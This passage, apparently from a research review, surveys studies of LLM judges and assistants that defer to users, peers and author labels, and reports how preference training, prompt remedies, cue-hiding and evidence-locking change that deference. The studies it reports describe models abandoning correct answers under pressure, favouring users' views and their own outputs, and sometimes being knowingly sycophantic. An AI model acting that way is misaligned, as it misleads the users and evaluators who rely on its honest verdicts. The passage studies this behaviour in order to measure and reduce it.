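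How much later judges can learn also depends on what earlier ones pass on. A yes or no doesn't show whether the judge was nearly undecided, and cascades form easily when choices are this coarse. The review explains that cascades usually don't form when people can adjust their choices by small amounts, because each choice then still reflects some private evidence. By the same reasoning, passing on exact probabilities should lose less information than passing on verdicts, provided that each judge adjusts its probability in response to the answers it reads.

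Developers may be able to predict such failures without running the whole system. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (November 2026) measured how a single agent's likelihood of sharing a post changed with the number of accounts it followed that had already shared it. Combined with a standard theory of cascades, these measurements predicted which posts would spread through a network of agents. Measurements that left out the number of accounts did not.

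A similar test for a judge would vary the share of earlier judges that chose the worse answer and record how often the next judge also chooses it. If 80% of earlier judges chose it and the next judge chooses it 60% of the time, van de Rijt's condition implies that the error should shrink. If the next judge chooses it 90% of the time, the error should grow.

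## Can endorsement-following be reduced without blocking learning?

A developer could stop errors from spreading between judges by training each judge to ignore the others, but the judges would then also miss good corrections. How many they miss is evidence about why models follow endorsements. If models do so only because training taught them to please, a remedy could remove the habit without changing how they respond to good evidence. If they weigh endorsements as evidence or copy them, the same process leads them to accept both right and wrong claims, so weakening it should also reduce useful learning.

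However, a remedy that also impairs learning is weaker evidence about why a model follows endorsements than one that doesn't. A model rewarded for keeping its answer whenever a user objects may learn to reject correct objections too, even if it originally gave in only to please the user.

In an early remedy, Wei and colleagues (2023) reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples in which the right answer did not depend on what the user believed. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, point out that the drawbacks of resisting the user's view were not measured.

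### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both sides in two-turn conversations. The model first answers a question alone. If it is right, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks, "Are you sure?" If it is wrong, it receives a reference note that supports the right answer. The researchers then calculate two rates:

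unsupported yielding = right answers abandoned under pressure / all initially right answers

rational updating = wrong answers corrected after the note / all initially wrong answers

The tests covered four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before any further training, average yielding ranged from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama-3.2-3B, and average updating ranged from 54% to 64%. When the same note began with "I think", as if the user were making the claim, updating fell by 7 to 15 points in every model. If sycophancy were the main cause of updating, it should have been at least as high with the user's version.

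Ma and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to teach the models to keep right answers under pressure, correct wrong answers after a note, or do both. The table shows the resulting changes for two of the models, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Yielding, pressure training | Updating, pressure training | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
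| Llama-3.1-8B, misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fact checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, misconceptions | −16.7 | −2.7 | −8.1 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, obscure facts | −41.6 | −3.4 | −18.4 | +3.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fact checking | −5.3 | −5.2 | −15.4 | −0.5 |
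| Gemma-3-4B, mathematics | −4.2 | +1.9 | −6.5 | +3.0 |

Pressure training's effect on updating varied widely across models and tasks. Llama-3.1's updating fell by more than 50 points on fact checking but rose by almost 10 on obscure facts. Llama-3.2-3B's fell by about 18 points on both fact checking and mathematics. Qwen3, which had rarely yielded before the training, yielded more on all four tasks after it. Training only on evidence raised Llama-3.1's updating in mathematics by 15.0 points, but it also raised yielding by 11.7. Supervised fine-tuning and steering, which shifts a model's internal activity along a chosen direction while it answers, had similar trade-offs.

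Joint training often improved both behaviours, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) report in *Pressure, What Pressure?* that a reward scoring resistance to pressure separately from fidelity to the context reduced sycophancy in five base models, and that each part of the reward controlled a separate aspect of behaviour. But improvement on a narrow target can hide harm elsewhere. Atwell and colleagues' BayesSFT, for example, reduced the extra influence of users but increased that of strangers.

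The largest losses in the table may also overstate the damage. On fact checking, Llama-3.1 originally abandoned 91% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 80% of its wrong ones after a note. Fact checking has few possible verdicts, so a model that changes its verdict after any second message will often land on the right one. Ma and colleagues did not test how an initially wrong model responds to an irrelevant note, so some of the lost corrections may never have been responses to evidence.

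The same gap affects their analysis of the models' internals. On the misconception questions, yielding and updating shared 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each, and across all tasks the two directions of change had cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84. But the researchers calculated both directions by comparing conversations with and without a second message, so any effect common to all second messages would make the directions look alike. When they removed the shared part of each direction before steering, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5.

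These results count against the view that deference is only sycophancy, but they don't show whether the models weighed the reference notes as evidence or copied from them. The notes always supported the right answer, so copying would have scored as well as weighing them.

### Wrong peers and right peers

Hussain and Nielbo made a similar comparison with other models in place of the user. They asked 23 open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, to answer questions alone and then again after reading that their peers unanimously preferred another answer. They measured resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right.

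The researchers tested six remedies. Devil's Advocate adds a peer with a different wrong answer, Question Distillation condenses the discussion, and Empowered Persona and Reflection are prompts meant to make the model more independent. Anchored Reconsideration is an instruction to change an answer only for a reason the model can name. The last remedy has the model reason through the question before answering. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

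| Remedy | Resistance, MMLU | Receptivity, MMLU | Resistance, GPQA | Receptivity, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

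On a graph of resistance against receptivity, the first five remedies and the untreated models fall close to one downward line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. The line explains 80% to 90% of the variation between these six points, depending on the dataset. They argue that right and wrong peers look the same in the prompt, so an instruction can only change how much weight the model gives to all of them. A careful reasoner with no other information would face the same trade-off, so we can't infer from the frontier why models follow their peers.

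A model can also use how sure it was of its first answer. If it used this well, it could defer mainly when it was likely to be wrong. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) calls a score a "brake" if it ranks harmful changes of answer above beneficial ones reliably enough to act on. None of the five prompts seems to have supplied such a score.

Reasoning before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in 20 MMLU subjects where models could work out the answer by reasoning, such as mathematics and physics. It made no clear difference in the 37 subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing the pattern across datasets, but a rater who knew only their criterion classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

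Whether a remedy improves accuracy overall depends on the peers. On MMLU, Reflection preserves 7.9 of every 100 right answers that wrong peers challenge, but prevents 15.3 of every 100 corrections that right peers could have prompted. It therefore raises accuracy only if wrong peers challenge right answers at least about twice as often as right peers challenge wrong ones. That may be true when the judge is stronger than its peers, but probably not when it is weaker.

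Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with a divided group, six unanimously wrong peers raised the rate of harmful revisions (right to wrong) from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six unanimously right peers raised the rate of beneficial revisions (wrong to right) only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

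But the divided group was a lopsided baseline that already favoured the right answer. Three peers gave that answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The final rates of 62.9% and 51.5% are much closer together, and the difference isn't universal. Qwen2.5-7B followed wrong peers 96% of the time and right peers 98%. In Hussain and Nielbo's larger models, the share of wrong answers that right peers corrected was greater than the share of right answers that wrong peers overturned, on all three datasets. Both weighing evidence and copying could produce this pattern if models are less sure of their wrong answers.

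Qu and colleagues also found that two common prompts reduced beneficial revisions as well as harmful ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revisions from 63.9% to 36.5%. Asking the model to reflect before finalising its answer cut harmful revisions to 41.2% and beneficial ones from 52.7% to 33.4%. In this experiment the models' first-round reasoning stayed in the conversation, so a model that had reasoned its way to a wrong answer could keep relying on that argument.

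### Hiding the cue

Evaluators can often reduce endorsement-following without changing the model, because they control the prompt and can delete names, vote counts and earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues' results suggest that hiding earlier verdicts helps a second judge catch the first judge's errors.

Telling a judge to ignore a cue is a poor substitute for removing it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models both sides of 60 disputes and varied which side belonged to the user. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by an average of 9.3 in log-odds. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side by 5.9. With the same instruction, Qwen2.5-7B was still heavily biased toward the user.

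Showing the models a blind verdict, from a copy of themselves that didn't know which side was the user's, worked better. They usually adopted it, but more often when it favoured the user. Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. Alternatively, the blind verdict and the user's opinion may have had more effect when they agreed. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using the blind verdict directly, which requires careful editing of the prompt but no second call to the model.

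Names are harder to hide than counts because the text can reveal the author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B identified the author of an anonymised scientific paper 42% of the time, compared with 11% for people. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges strongly favoured medical answers from their own model even when names were hidden, and that revealing the names slightly reduced this preference.

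In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so that writing style could not influence the scores. Without labels, the models no longer favoured their own selections. Labelling a set "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, whoever had made the selection. Deleting a label therefore removes the label's effect, but not the effect of a style that the judge recognises or prefers.

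Another option is to ask the model for a verdict before showing it the cue. This protects the result only if the evaluator keeps the first verdict, because the models in both peer experiments had already answered alone and still switched. The evaluator can also compare the verdicts from before and after the cue, case by case, to see how much the cue matters. This comparison needs a baseline in which the model is asked again without the cue.

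### Turning an opinion into a question

The evaluator can also rephrase an opinion as a question, which keeps the subject but removes the assertion. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each one as statements, beliefs and convictions. They had two model judges score the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. Replies to the questions scored near zero, while replies to the other versions scored higher, especially when the user sounded certain.

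The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question. That version is a form of masking, because the answering model never receives the opinion.

Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because a question expresses no view and a model answering it has little opportunity to agree excessively or avoid disagreement. Dubois and colleagues didn't test whether the answers stayed accurate, and they warn that rewriting may change what the user meant. Changing "Most people prefer B" to "Is B better?" in a judge's prompt removes the pressure to agree, but also removes any information the majority's view contained.

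Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, left the opinion in place and had the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. They measured the effect of the suggestion as follows:

S = log₁₀[share of "yes" answers when nudged toward yes / share of "yes" answers when nudged away]

When users confidently suggested answers to debate questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.40, meaning it answered "yes" about 25 times as often when nudged toward that answer. The method reduced the score to 0.02, or almost equal rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 already leaned away from users' suggestions, and the method pushed it further away. Bhalla and Gligorić report that models still responded to genuine evidence. Most of the peer remedies lacked this selectivity. The method requires ten worked examples in every prompt, and Bhalla and Gligorić tested it on questions with no agreed answer, so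 the results can't show whether it improves accuracy.

Instructions can reduce sycophancy if they are specific enough. In *FIGS* (2026), a prompt with rules for holding a position and guidance on warmth cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2%, with almost no loss of warranted validation. A stricter prompt reduced sycophancy further in all four models tested, but they then failed to give warranted validation in 8% to 42% of cases. *FIGS* did not test whether the models kept learning from evidence.

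### Fixing the evidence before the preference

If a judge forms a preference from a label and then looks for reasons, making it collect the reasons first might reduce the label's influence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tests this with a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, and quotes the passages that support each note. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it can't edit, and the scores decide the verdict.

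Five small judges first saw false labels for the summaries' authors and then saw the true ones. Ordinary judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction, while judges using the procedure changed 5% to 22%. In most of the experiments the summaries were two paraphrases by the same model, so a tie was usually the right verdict. The procedure made ties much more common, which probably explains some of the verdicts' stability. Ties can't explain all of it, because judges that only reasoned through the same criteria also declared many ties and still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. The study gives no confidence intervals, and it's unclear how well the procedure works when one answer is better.

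Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested a stricter version on 1,500 pairs of answers with known human preferences. The judge wrote down the evidence in one call, then chose a winner in a second call without seeing the original answers. Agreement with the human preferences fell from 75.3% under ordinary judging to 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 75.8% to 70.0% for GPT-5. Both judges also changed their verdicts more often when the answers swapped places, and Claude used more than three times as many output tokens.

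Asking for evidence and a verdict in a single call did no such harm. But Singh didn't add endorsements, and in *Faithful or Fabricated?* reasoning through criteria without locking the notes gave little protection against labels. Locked notes make more sense when the endorsement is part of the material and the evaluator can't remove it, since an evaluator who can delete it has little reason to accept the harm.

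### When to hide an endorsement and when to use it

An evaluator should hide endorsements when the purpose is to get an independent measurement. *K-Bench* (2026), which compares AI agents on scientific tasks, removed model and company names from everything the judges saw, including folder names, and withheld the cost per token because it could reveal the company. A judge that knew which agent was most popular might score it higher because of its reputation, and the benchmark would then partly measure what people already believed.

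A shopping agent choosing a washing machine can't test whether it will break down after three years, but owners can report that theirs did. Hiding their reviews would remove some of the best evidence available.

When an endorser's accuracy is known, the evaluator can get the judge's verdict without showing it the endorsement, then combine the two by calculation. Suppose a judge is 70% confident that A is better, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time prefers B. The odds in favour of B are (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.7 to 1, which gives B a probability of 63%. The evaluator can then base the endorsement's weight on the reviewer's record, as Qu and colleagues recommend, rather than on how the judge reacts to the reviewer's title. The calculation assumes that the judge's confidence is accurate and that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's.
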